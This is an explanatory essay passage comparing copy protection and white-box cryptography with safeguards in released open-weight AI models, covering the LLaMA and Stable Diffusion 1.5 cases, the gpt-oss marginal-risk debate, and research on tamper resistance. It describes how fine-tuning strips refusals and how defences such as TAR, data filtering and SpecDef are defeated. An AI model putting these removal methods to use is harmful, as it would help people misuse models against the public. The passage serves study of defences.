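Within months of the first discs' release, hackers had extracted keys from software players. One 128-bit key that circulated in early 2007 worked on all the discs then on sale. In April the body that runs AACS sent legal letters to websites that had published the key, which led more people to repost it. The body also revoked the compromised keys, so users of the affected software had to install an update to play new discs. About a week before the first discs with the new protection were due in shops, people reported recovering the new key from a preview copy.

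Revoking a leaked key did not protect discs already sold. Each disc permanently stores its encrypted keys, so the leaked key will open those discs for as long as they last. AACS could renew its protection only because studios kept releasing new films that customers wanted to watch. Each revocation protected the new releases until somebody extracted another key.

### Hiding a key in software

Makers of software players had a harder job than makers of disc players because they couldn't seal a key inside a chip. In *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation*, Chow, Eisen and colleagues (2002) proposed a way to hide the key in the program itself. They assumed that the attacker can read every part of the program, watch it run and change anything in it. An ordinary implementation of AES gives no protection against such an attacker, who can read the key from memory.

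Such an attacker can also decrypt a film by running the program, even if the key is hidden. Chow and colleagues argued that one customer using one compromised computer does little harm. They wanted to stop that customer from publishing a key or code that would defeat the protection on everybody else's machines.

Their method replaces the steps of AES with tables in which the program looks up each result. In a toy example with single digits, suppose the secret key is 3, and the first step adds it to a digit and keeps the last digit of the sum. A plain table for this step reveals the key, because the entry for 0 is 3. The designer therefore shuffles the ten possible results at random and builds the next table to undo the shuffle before applying the next step. The program still gives the right answers, but the first table no longer reveals anything about the key, because for any key from 0 to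 9, some shuffle would have produced the same table.

A single table covering all of AES would hide the key best, but it would take up 5.4 × 10^39 bytes. Chow and colleagues instead used many small tables, which total 770,048 bytes. This let attackers study how the tables fit together.

Olivier Billet, Henri Gilbert and Charaf Ech-Chatbi did so two years later. Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi (2005), in *Cryptanalysis of a White Box AES Implementation*, found that although no single table reveals the key, the tables for a complete round of AES do reveal something about the shuffles. Everybody knows what AES does in a round apart from the key, so only certain shuffles are consistent with the results. The attack works roughly like this:

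1. Feed values into the tables for one round, changing one byte at a time and keeping the others fixed.
2. Compare the results to remove the irregular part of each shuffle, leaving only a disguise that linear equations can describe.
3. Solve those equations.
4. Combine the results from three consecutive rounds to recover the full 128-bit key.

The attack takes fewer than 2^30 steps, which is little work for a personal computer. It depends on having the program, so it does not weaken AES itself. Someone with only the ciphertext would still have 2^128 possible keys to try.

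Chow and colleagues conjectured that no perfect long-term defence against such attackers exists, and described their goal as "a usefully dark shade of gray". They recommended regular software updates, so that each version would have to resist attack only until the next one arrived. They also suggested giving different customers differently scrambled programs, to make it harder for one ready-made attack to work on all of them.

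### The WhibOx contests

Companies use white-box cryptography for copy protection and mobile payments, often with secret designs. According to WhibOx's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* (2017), they keep the designs secret partly because sound ones are hard to find. The WhibOx contests test the state of the art in public. Designers submit a program with a hidden key, and anyone may download it and try to extract the key. The program earns points until someone succeeds.

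In the first contest, in 2017, attackers broke all 94 submissions, 86% of them in less than a day. Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko of the University of Luxembourg won with a program that lasted 28 days. They won again in 2019, when three programs were still unbroken at the close, according to WhibOx (2019). Researchers later published an attack that broke all three.

The 2021 contest moved to ECDSA, a widely used elliptic-curve signature algorithm that proved even harder to protect. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022) reports that attackers broke all 97 submissions within 35 hours. Each ECDSA signature uses a secret number that must never repeat, because two signatures that share it give two equations in two unknowns, one of which is the key. An attacker who can edit the program can try to force a repeat.

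In the latest contest, also on ECDSA, a team from the French security company IDEMIA submitted the strongest program, and a team from Germany's cybersecurity agency and an independent researcher submitted the second strongest. The scoreboards in WhibOx (2024) indicate that each team broke the other's program.

These results probably understate what a determined company could do. In 2019, the rules limited each program to 20 MB and one second of running time, and many entrants may have submitted experiments. But the attackers had only weeks or months, and the top prize in 2024 was $600. Nobody has yet produced a public design that stays secure for years once the attacker has a copy.

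White-box cryptography remains useful because a service can combine it with regular updates. A streaming company can change the keys in its app every few weeks and refuse to send new films to old versions, so a thief who extracts last month's key can open only the films it protected.

### The closest match for released weights

Neither recorded ciphertext nor released weights can be recalled, but whoever holds the ciphertext has to wait for an advance in mathematics or computing to read it. The sender can also choose an algorithm with a security margin meant to last longer than the secret needs to be kept. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can use it immediately and start trying to remove its safeguards the same day.

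Old hardware is also a poor comparison for released model weights, because its owners usually want the protection and will pay to replace it. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it doesn't want to replace it with a safer one.

White-box cryptography is closer to the case of released weights, because the attacker holds the program and can change all of it. But its designers were protecting a key and could accept that a customer would go on using the program, whereas with released weights the use itself may be the harm. The two defences that Chow and colleagues recommended are also unavailable. A developer can't force an update on people who run the model themselves, and an ordinary open release gives everybody the same file, so a method that strips the safeguard from one copy works on all of them.

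A released model is therefore most like a DVD. Once the studio sells a disc, the buyer whom the copy protection is meant to restrain plays it on a machine the studio doesn't control. When the protection failed, it failed for every disc already sold. AACS improved the protection on later discs, much as a developer can put a better safeguard into its next model, but neither improvement protects copies already released.

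The DVD comparison understates how hard it is to protect released weights, because a model that has learned to refuse a dangerous question has no key protecting the answer. DVD players did have a key to hide, and CSS might have lasted longer with a better cipher and better hardware.

In another respect, the comparison can be too harsh. Every disc holds a complete film, but if data filtering succeeds, the model doesn't contain the dangerous material, and the holder has to find it elsewhere and train the model on it.

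## Why released weights cannot be migrated

Suppose that in January a company publishes an open-weight model trained to refuse to write malware. A translator downloads it and runs it on her own computer because her clients' documents are confidential. Someone who wants to write malware downloads it too, but it refuses. In March a researcher discovers that an hour of fine-tuning on a rented processor stops the refusals without making the model worse at programming.

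### What the company can do

With ordinary software, a researcher usually tells the maker about a flaw first and publishes it once a fix has gone out, so most users are safe by the time attackers read about it. Waiting achieves less with released weights, because no fix will reach the copies people already have. If the researcher stays silent, the malware writer lacks the method only until someone else finds it. Whether the researcher publishes or waits doesn't affect the translator, since the safeguard was never there to protect her.

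The company starts by training a better safeguard. This may take a few weeks if the model only needs more refusal training. If the company decides to filter knowledge of malware out of the training data, it has to retrain the model from scratch, which costs far more. Nothing changes for either user until the company has finished.

In June it publishes version 2. Before switching, the translator has to check that the new model handles legal documents as well as the old one did. If she fine-tuned version 1 on her own glossary, she has to do that again. She gets nothing from the new safeguard, so she will probably switch only if version 2 translates better. If version 2 is better at programming, the malware writer may find it worth trying to strip its safeguard too, and can still use version 1 if that fails.

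The company then withdraws version 1 from its website. This mainly affects people who don't have it yet. An honest newcomer uses version 2, while a newcomer who wants version 1 has to find a copy elsewhere. The translator's copy still works, but she may get an error message if she moves to a new computer and her software tries to download the model again. The malware writer is unaffected because he or she saved the file in January.

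Finally, the company changes the licence. OpenAI published gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which, according to OpenAI's help pages, allows broad use, modification and redistribution. Those rights are irrevocable for anyone who complies with the licence, so a developer can attach stricter terms to its next version but can't withdraw the rights of people who already have the old one. Some licences, however, such as CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which covers the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, require users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. The translator might well comply with such a term, but the malware writer is already prepared to commit a crime and probably wouldn't. The company also can't enforce the term against someone whose identity it doesn't know.

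### The five conditions applied

The web could move to ML-KEM because it met five conditions: someone had the authority to decide on the change, updates could reach the deployed copies, the holders of those copies were willing to update, the replacement was better, and relying parties could refuse the old version. The company in the example has a replacement and controls what it publishes next, but nobody has authority over the copies already released. Each person who has altered and republished the model decides separately what to do with that version.

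Developers can't send updates to private copies of released weights. Firefox regularly checks Mozilla's servers for updates, but a weights file does nothing until a program loads it. Developers usually can't find out who needs an update either, because a model that runs locally normally sends no logs or usage data to anyone, as *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* explains. Companies that host open models for customers are an exception.

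The makers of the program that loads the weights could in principle have it check a list of withdrawn models, much as a browser can check whether an authority has revoked a certificate. Someone using the model for translation might leave the check on. But someone using it to write malware can keep an old copy of the program or, since much of this software is open source, delete the check.

The third condition fails for the malware writer, who prefers the old version because its safeguard is weaker. A bank can refuse an outdated phone's connections, but a downloaded model needs only hardware and electricity to run. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper of MIT cites an Internet Watch Foundation finding that people who generate sexual abuse images of children prefer open models because they work offline, with little chance that anyone will moderate or detect the material.

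Some misuse depends on a third party who can refuse to help. A person who plans a biological attack with a model's help may still have to order DNA from a company, which can turn down a dangerous order whichever model helped to prepare it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call for more rigorous screening of such orders in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. The company is the closest thing released weights have to a relying party, although it refuses the order rather than the model, and someone who generates an abusive image at home doesn't need to order anything.

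### Releasing only part of a model

A developer can also keep the power to refuse by not handing over everything. Casper and colleagues discuss three ways to do this.

A language model passes its input through a series of layers. In a split deployment, the developer publishes most of the layers and runs the rest on its own server. The user's computer must contact that server for every piece of text the model generates, so the developer can cut off a user or replace the layers it kept. The constant communication slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, especially if the developer kept only a few.

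Hardware locking lets a model run only on approved secure chips. It requires specialised equipment that many users don't have, and Casper and colleagues think it could help only in niche applications.

The third method is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The developer publishes an encrypted model, but only the developer can encrypt the inputs, so every question has to pass through its server. With current software, this is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, and the larger gpt-oss model has more than a thousand times as many.

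Casper and colleagues suggest these as stages on the way to an open-weight release in the usual sense, which would let users run the whole model independently. The developer gives people limited access, watches for uses it didn't expect, and corrects the safeguards while it still controls every copy. Once it publishes the full weights, it can no longer correct the safeguards in every copy.

### A leaked key and a leaked model

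A stolen key is useful only with the things it protects. Its owner can switch to a new key to keep later messages safe, and relying parties can stop accepting signatures made with the old one.

Someone who obtains a model's weights needs nothing more from the developer. The file for the larger gpt-oss model encodes all of the model's abilities, from translation to programming, and the holder can apply them to tasks nobody had thought of when OpenAI published it. The holder can also make as many copies as storage allows. Unlike replacing a stolen key, which limits the damage, training a new model does not limit what people can do with the old one.

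### LLaMA and Stable Diffusion 1.5

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. It offered the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. A week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and it spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to one another, so there is no central server to shut down.

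Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, removed copies of LLaMA at Meta's request. GitHub, a code-sharing site, removed a script that fetched the weights. Neither site could delete the copies on people's own computers. In June, US senators Blumenthal and Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the model's "unrestrained availability". They argued that companies can adapt centralised models when people abuse them, whereas a released model "will always be available to bad actors".

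LLaMA had few safeguards to remove. The senators gave an example in which each model was asked to write a note pretending to be someone's son and asking for money. ChatGPT refused, but LLaMA complied. The leak is therefore evidence about whether a developer can recall a model, but it provides little evidence about how well safeguards in the weights resist removal.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, and its developers trained it on images listed in LAION's huge index of pictures on the web. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the index contained links to sexual abuse images of children. LAION took the index down and released a cleaned version eight months later, with more than 2,000 links removed. The cleaned version did not change models already trained on the old index, and the Stanford researcher David Thiel said the next step was to withdraw those models.

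The American company Runway removed the model from Hugging Face in late August 2024, days after a Berkeley researcher asked why it was still there. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that nobody was actively maintaining. NIST can follow a deprecation with a ban that federal agencies must obey, but Runway could only take down its own page.

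Others soon provided copies. The software group Comfy-Org uploaded one for testing old models and for other technical uses. Its *Stable Diffusion v1.5* describes the file as "hash-identical" to the one Runway had taken down. People normally compare hashes to make sure an attacker hasn't tampered with a file, but a hostile user can use the same check to confirm that a copy lacks any later safeguard.

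Honest users also wanted the old model. In the Hugging Face forum thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, someone who had hoped to train the model further found only an error message and got directions to another copy with the same content, also on Hugging Face. That copy's download count on the site was 3.77 million in April 2025 and 2.36 million in November, 14 months after the withdrawal. The count for a companion model that repaints parts of an image fell further, from 3.31 million to 476,000.

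These counts cover only recent downloads, so they can fall, and programs that fetch the model automatically probably account for many of them. The decline is consistent with ordinary users moving to newer models. Even so, more than a year after Runway took the model down, anyone could still download it from the same website.

### The dispute over marginal risk

When OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in August 2025, it acknowledged in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune them to bypass refusals or cause harm, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. Before release, OpenAI therefore tried to make the larger model dangerous, and concluded that even the altered version stayed below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

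OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what attackers already had, known as the model's marginal risk. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, say they gave this question more weight than in earlier releases because OpenAI would have no meaningful way to intervene afterwards. On most biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the altered gpt-oss. The researchers judged the marginal risk to be small but warned that the results were noisy. They had not fine-tuned the rival models for harm, so the comparison probably understates what attackers could already do with them.

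According to the marginal-risk argument, keeping gpt-oss private protects nobody if an attacker can already download an equally capable Chinese model. This depends on the Chinese model staying available, since a model that its developer could recall would not be a safe basis for comparison. People who stress marginal risk therefore share their critics' assumption that release is irreversible, but disagree with them about what a developer should conclude from it.

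Özcan and colleagues object that the baseline for comparison rises with each release. Suppose the best open model succeeds at some dangerous task 10% of the time, and each new release raises the rate by two percentage points. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds very little, but after 25 releases the rate is 60%. Nobody can bring it down again, because the released models remain available. Wallace and colleagues make the same point about their own method, and write that developers should also consider absolute risk, since a series of small increases could otherwise reach high or critical levels.

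OpenAI judged gpt-oss against a fixed limit and against what others had published, and it passed both tests. The two tests won't always give the same result. Wallace and colleagues think that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models may reach the High level. A developer could then find that the fixed limit rules out releasing its model, even though the model passes the comparison because it adds little to what others have published.

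Özcan and colleagues also complain that OpenAI made its decision without external oversight. That is true, though outside reviewers did examine the testing. One was METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, which could advise OpenAI but not stop the release. OpenAI told METR that it had adopted 9 of the group's 17 recommendations, and METR believed that the company had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent ones.

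Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published open models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. Defenders of the gpt-oss release can point out that withholding it would have gained very little time, but if every developer reasons like this, none has a reason to stop releasing models. Özcan and colleagues therefore want shared standards, with stricter conditions for releasing more capable models.

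Casper and colleagues, like the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, treat release as irreversible, and they want developers to build in safeguards and test them against tampering beforehand, but few developers do. When Casper and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release.

However, a comparison of marginal risk covers only the abilities that the developer thought to test, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that gpt-oss may have effects in areas they did not measure. Soon after the LLaMA leak, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that nobody fully knew what such models could do, so each widely distributed model increased the chance that someone would discover a truly dangerous feature, CyberScoop reports. If someone discovers such a feature in a hosted model, its operator can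 respond.

### Open scrutiny and the move to newer models

Supporters of open release argue that outsiders find flaws the developer missed. Blumenthal and Hawley granted in their letter that open access can expose vulnerabilities to a larger community that can find fixes. Casper and colleagues mention DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a near-frontier model. Casper also argues in his talk that open models spread power more widely, and says it is hard to overstate these benefits. He wants open models to be safer, and does not argue that companies should stop publishing them.

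These benefits are real, but a fix that outsiders find goes into the next model, not the copies already released. Public review caught HAWK's weakness before anyone depended on it, and a developer could try to do the same by letting outside researchers study a model before publishing the weights. That helps only if the early copies stay with those researchers. Meta restricted access to LLaMA, but the weights leaked within a week.

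Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, saw the senators' letter as a threat to open source. In *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, he argues that open source is an easy target because officials find it hard to control and some companies with closed products would like their competitors to disappear. Closed developers do gain from restrictions on open ones, so their claims about risk deserve careful scrutiny, but their motives don't affect whether anyone can recall a released copy. The letter asked Meta questions and did not propose a ban.

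Old models may matter less each year as users leave them for better ones, and the download figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are some evidence of this. Careless or casual misuse of an old model should then decline, but this is less reassuring about someone who keeps an old model because it lacks a new safeguard.

How quickly such a copy loses its value depends on the kind of harm. A model's knowledge of particular software flaws becomes less useful as people update their software. Instructions for making a known pathogen and the ability to produce abusive images don't go out of date in this way. An attacker who stops using the old model may switch to a newer open model and strip its safeguards, which makes the old model less important without reducing the danger.

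### Stolen weights

A company that never publishes its weights can still lose control of them. If a thief copies the file, the company can update its own servers but not the stolen copy, which runs without the company's filters and account checks. Nobody can deny the thief access to that copy. In some respects this is worse than an open release, because the company may not know about the theft and independent researchers have no copy they can use to study the danger.

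LLaMA is the nearest public example, although Meta had given the weights to researchers and nobody is known to have broken into Meta's servers. Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that the model had ended up "in the worst place of all". It was still fairly closed to the general public, but any malicious person who looked for it could get it.

Closed weights are only as safe as the computers that hold them, as supporters of open models can fairly point out. But an open release makes the weights available to everyone at once, while a theft may never happen, and a thief may prefer to keep the file private. Because their weights could be stolen, closed developers also have reason to want safeguards that work inside the weights, the only ones a thief would have to remove.

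## What confidence in a safeguard inside the weights rests on

Confidence in a cryptographic scheme can rest on a hard problem, a reduction to it, a choice of key sizes and a record of failed public attacks. Few schemes have all four, and even AES lacks a reduction.

Developers have three main ways to put a safeguard in the weights. They can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, train it against simulated tampering, or keep dangerous material out of its training data. The evidence for all three comes from experiments in which researchers fine-tune the protected model for a limited time and measure how much of the unwanted capability returns.

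### Refusal training

Refusal training takes the least work of these methods because the developer can add it to a finished model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reports that it gives substantial protection against people who only type requests. It gives much less protection against people who change the weights. Researchers measure these attackers' effort in fine-tuning steps. Each step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of examples. O'Brien and colleagues report that refusal training and similar methods have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps.

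No computationally hard problem protects a model's refusals, since nothing makes fine-tuning harder for an attacker than for the developer. Refusals also have no equivalent of key size. A developer can train the model on more examples of refusals, but nobody has shown that this makes the refusals harder to remove by a predictable amount.

### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues published a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, in August 2024. The developer acts out the attack during training and adjusts the model until the attack stops working:

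1. Start with a model that already has a simpler safeguard.
2. Fine-tune a copy of it on dangerous material for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. Measure what the copy has learned, and adjust the original so that the same attack would achieve less.
4. At the same time, adjust the original to keep its answers on harmless subjects.
5. Repeat this 750 times with different attacks.

The measure in step 3 mattered a great deal. Earlier researchers had tried to maximize the attacker's error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then fell, so a slightly longer attack succeeded. They instead rewarded the model for leaving the attacked copy uncertain, with its guesses spread evenly over the possible next words. This eventually worked for the whole length of the simulated attack.

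The team tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The team ran 26 fine-tuning attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other two subjects, most of them 500 steps long.

| Score on WMDP questions (%) | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
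|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| TAR before the attacks | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| TAR after the attacks, on average | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Best rival method after the attacks, on average | 61.3 | 44.3 | 41.3 |
| General knowledge lost with TAR (percentage points) | 12.6 | 11.7 | 7.5 |

These results were much better than any reported before, and the team tried hard to break its own method, adding new attacks whenever one defeated an early version. But the scores after the attacks are averages, and a real attacker can choose the most effective attack. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less resistant to some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from the attacks used in its training.

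The loss of general knowledge also makes the scores harder to interpret. A model can score 25% because it has lost one kind of knowledge or because the training has damaged it more widely, and both happened here to some extent. TAR did less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

### Leaving the dangerous material out

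O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to prevent the model from learning the material at all. Their full filter first searches each training document for technical terms, using a list that another language model compiled from 24,453 biology documents. More than 90% of the documents contain too few of these terms to need further review. A small classifier then checks the rest and discards those that look dangerous, using less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The stricter version skips the classifier and discards every document flagged in the first search, about 8% of the main training text.

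The team then trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the filter, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense. To test whether the missing knowledge would return, the team fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of biology text related to biological threats. It reports substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times what the earlier methods it tested had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles did not bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid another safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous text.

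The team took more care than most in measuring knowledge. They found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biosecurity questions, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that presents each option separately and compares the probability the model assigns to each. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

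The experiment tested the models with harmless stand-in questions about facts, and answering these is a long way from helping someone build a weapon. The models were also weaker than others of their size, and the team had not trained them to follow instructions. The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues say that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They think good training material may be harder for an attacker to get than computing time, but they did not measure how much harder.

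Filtering also predictably fails when an attacker supplies the missing information, since the team found that a filtered model could use a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but none of the team's combinations withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. This failure is less serious than one where the model supplies the facts itself, because an attacker who already has the right text gains less from the model.

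The team tried to strengthen the protection further by mixing deliberately false documents about biological threats into the training data. This did not help, and fine-tuning on the documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that the documents taught the models enough biological vocabulary to guess better. So although a developer can make the filter stricter, nobody knows how much protection each increase adds.

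Filtering training data probably works only for some kinds of harm. When other researchers filtered out abusive and generally harmful text, the resulting models were not consistently harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a tendency to obey from almost any text. If they are right, filtering can keep a model from learning dangerous facts about virology, but not from complying too readily with requests.

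### What happened when others repeated the tests

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (ICLR 2025), Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues re-examined TAR and an older method, RepNoise. They repeated the original attacks with small changes, such as a different random seed, the number that determines how the computer shuffles the training examples. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes to the seed, training software, prompt wording or data overturned conclusions from the original tests. An attacker can try again with another seed, so a safeguard that survives only some seeds offers little protection.

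Researchers previously used their own attacks and measures, which made results hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common test. The team applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, mostly of 8 billion weights or fewer, and had a program try 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. An automatic judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. The team counted an attack only if the model's score on a test of general ability fell by no more than a tenth. Without that condition, some attacked models complied with everything but were too incompetent to be much use.

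In every one of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added a defence. TAR, the best of these defences, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but before any attack the model with TAR scored only about 18% on the ability test, compared with about 45% for the original model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and part came from answers in the wrong format.

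Hossain and colleagues then applied each of seven defences to three models. Four of the defences made almost no difference on two of the models. Two others badly damaged the Llama models and still left them harmful after an attack. The defences were more useful against a deliberately weak attack, limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful examples. With carefully chosen settings, one defence lowered the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Protection against weak attacks is useful because ordinary fine-tuning for harmless purposes also weakens safeguards, and most people who do it don't want to remove them.

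Zloczower and colleagues changed only the length of the attack. They built each of six defences into four models, then fine-tuned the protected models on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps at three speeds. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it started. On Llama-3.1, at the highest speed, the six protected models finished with harmfulness scores within 0.013 of the unprotected model's.

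The figure of 72 out of 72 is slightly less damning than it sounds, because it counts any increase, and the smallest was only 0.022. One defence, VAA, kept the model Zephyr below 0.07 throughout, although the defended model was also considerably less capable than the original. Each run used a single random seed. But Zloczower and colleagues give a convincing explanation for the result. They surveyed 15 defences and found that each protects the model only near its released state or against a short imagined attack. The developer has to set the length of that imagined attack before release, so an attacker can train for longer.

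Unlike TamperBench and *A Few Steps Further*, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested filtered training data. It measured how many steps a model needed to reach 60% on the WMDP biosecurity questions. At one training speed, the strictly filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues took about 126 steps. At a lower speed, it had not reached 60% after 510. A model protected with TAR did not reach 60% at the lowest speed tested, and at the others it took roughly three to seven times as many steps as an unprotected model.

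The figure of 126 steps does not simply replace the earlier 10,000, because Rosati and colleagues appear to have used the full set of questions, including those that a model can answer by picking the longest option. The filtered model scored 41% before the attack began, and some of what it learned may have been how to take the test. Even so, two reasonable tests give very different results for the same safeguard, and nobody has settled which is closer to the truth. The Rosati group's results also count against RepNoise, which Rosati had helped to invent, so the group was not just criticising other people's work.

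Outsiders found serious problems with TAR after a few months. Filtering has been open to public attack for little more than a year, which is less time than HAWK was before it failed.

### An attempt at a guarantee

Rosati and colleagues wanted a safeguard whose strength they could derive mathematically. Their method, SpecDef, tries to make fine-tuning so slow that it fails.

In fine-tuning, a program repeatedly calculates which direction to move the weights from their current values to reduce the error, then moves them slightly that way. The right step size depends on how quickly the slope of the error changes. If it changes quickly, a long step overshoots the low point and leaves the error higher than before.

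Suppose a model has only two weights, and the ground curves a million times more sharply along one than along the other. If the gentler curvature is 1, any step size above 0.000002 overshoots in the sharp direction. At that size, each step along the gentle direction covers at most 0.0002% of the remaining distance, so it takes about 350,000 steps to get halfway. Real programs use cleverer methods, but sharp curvature slows them too. For smooth, bowl-shaped ground, Rosati and colleagues use a standard result for the best method of this type, which needs about

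√(2*Ld*² / *ε*) − 1

steps, where *L* is the sharpest curvature, *d* is the distance to the lowest point and *ε* is the error that the person doing the training will accept. Making *L* a million times larger multiplies the number of steps by about a thousand.

SpecDef increases the curvature without changing what the model does. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3. Multiplying by 20,000 and then by 0.0003 gives the same result. But if training changes the second number by 0.001, the overall multiplier changes by 0.002 in the original and by 20 in the altered version. SpecDef does this to whole layers by amplifying the directions in which a layer already stretches its input most and adding another layer that shrinks them by the same factor.

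Rosati and colleagues prove that the sharpest curvature is at least as large as the layer's greatest stretch multiplied by quantities that depend on the neighbouring layers. One of these quantities measures how well the layers' main directions line up, and the guaranteed minimum is low when they line up badly. They chose the stretch by experiment. With a factor of 10,000 on five layers of Llama-3.1-8B, every attempt to restore its biosecurity knowledge wrecked the model, usually within about a dozen steps. They found the same with OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model. Before any fine-tuning, scores on ordinary tests changed by about one percentage point at most, even with a factor of a billion. Protecting ten layers of the gpt-oss model took less than 15 seconds.

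The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The error changes smoothly as the weights change.
- The person fine-tunes by following the slope, as nearly everyone does. Three methods that also estimate the curvature failed too once the factor was high enough.
- The person cannot afford to train a new model from scratch and does not train another model to imitate this one.
- The person does not reorganise the weights before starting.

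Even when these hold, the formula gives a number of steps that is sure to be enough, and a particular run may need fewer. With small factors, some runs learned faster than on the untouched model. SpecDef also blocks all fine-tuning, including the harmless kind, so the translator would ruin her model by training it on a legal glossary.

### Why the guarantee fails against an informed opponent

The fourth assumption is the weak one. SpecDef rewrites the weights without changing the model's behaviour, and someone who knows this can easily reverse the change by rewriting them again. SpecDef has no key to keep secret, so it cannot meet Kerckhoffs's principle.

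Rosati and colleagues themselves proved a limit that applies to their method and many similar ones. They show that, under fairly mild conditions, the only way to raise the curvature as far as one likes without changing the model's behaviour is through the size of the weights. An opponent can then reduce the greatest stretch from *M* to the *k*th root of *M* by making the model roughly *k* times as large. For example, roughly tripling the model's size reduces a stretch of a billion to a thousand.

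The attacker's work therefore grows only with the logarithm of the developer's factor. Squaring the factor, for example from a thousand to a million, only doubles the size of the model that the attacker has to train. SpecDef's adjustable setting works in almost the opposite way to a cipher's key length, because doubling the length of a key squares the number of keys to search.

The team measured this on a small model with 360 million weights. With a factor of 10 million on every layer, the attacker's version needed about ten times as many weights. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. These increases might deter a hobbyist with an old computer but would be unlikely to deter a professional team.

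Rosati and colleagues recommend SpecDef only for safety, for example to stop people from removing refusals by accident, and not for security, where someone is trying to defeat the protection. For security, their proof gives researchers a reason not to spend years inventing variations on an approach that cannot work. They suggest looking instead at traditional security techniques, including special hardware and functional encryption, which lets a key holder learn one chosen result from encrypted data and nothing else.

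### Could cryptography hide the weights?

White-box cryptography is meant to hide only a key. Theoretical cryptographers have studied a broader problem, program obfuscation, which is to turn any program into one that behaves identically but whose code reveals nothing useful. A developer might combine a model with a filter that refuses dangerous requests, obfuscate the two together, and publish the result. If the obfuscation worked, nobody could find where the filter ended and the model began.

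In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Boaz Barak, Oded Goldreich and five colleagues proved that the strongest form of this is impossible in general. They asked for code that tells its holder nothing beyond what he or she could learn by running the program on chosen inputs. Their counterexample uses two long random numbers, *a* and *b*, and two programs:

- Program C returns *b* if its input is *a*, and otherwise returns 0.
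- Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on *a*, and reports whether the answer is *b*.

Someone who has the code of both programs can run D on C, and D will return yes. This works however thoroughly the code is scrambled, because scrambled code still has to run. Someone who can only try inputs will almost certainly never guess *a*, so to them C looks just like a program that always returns 0. Having the code therefore reveals more than trying inputs does. Barak and colleagues combined C and D into one program that no method can obfuscate in this strong sense.

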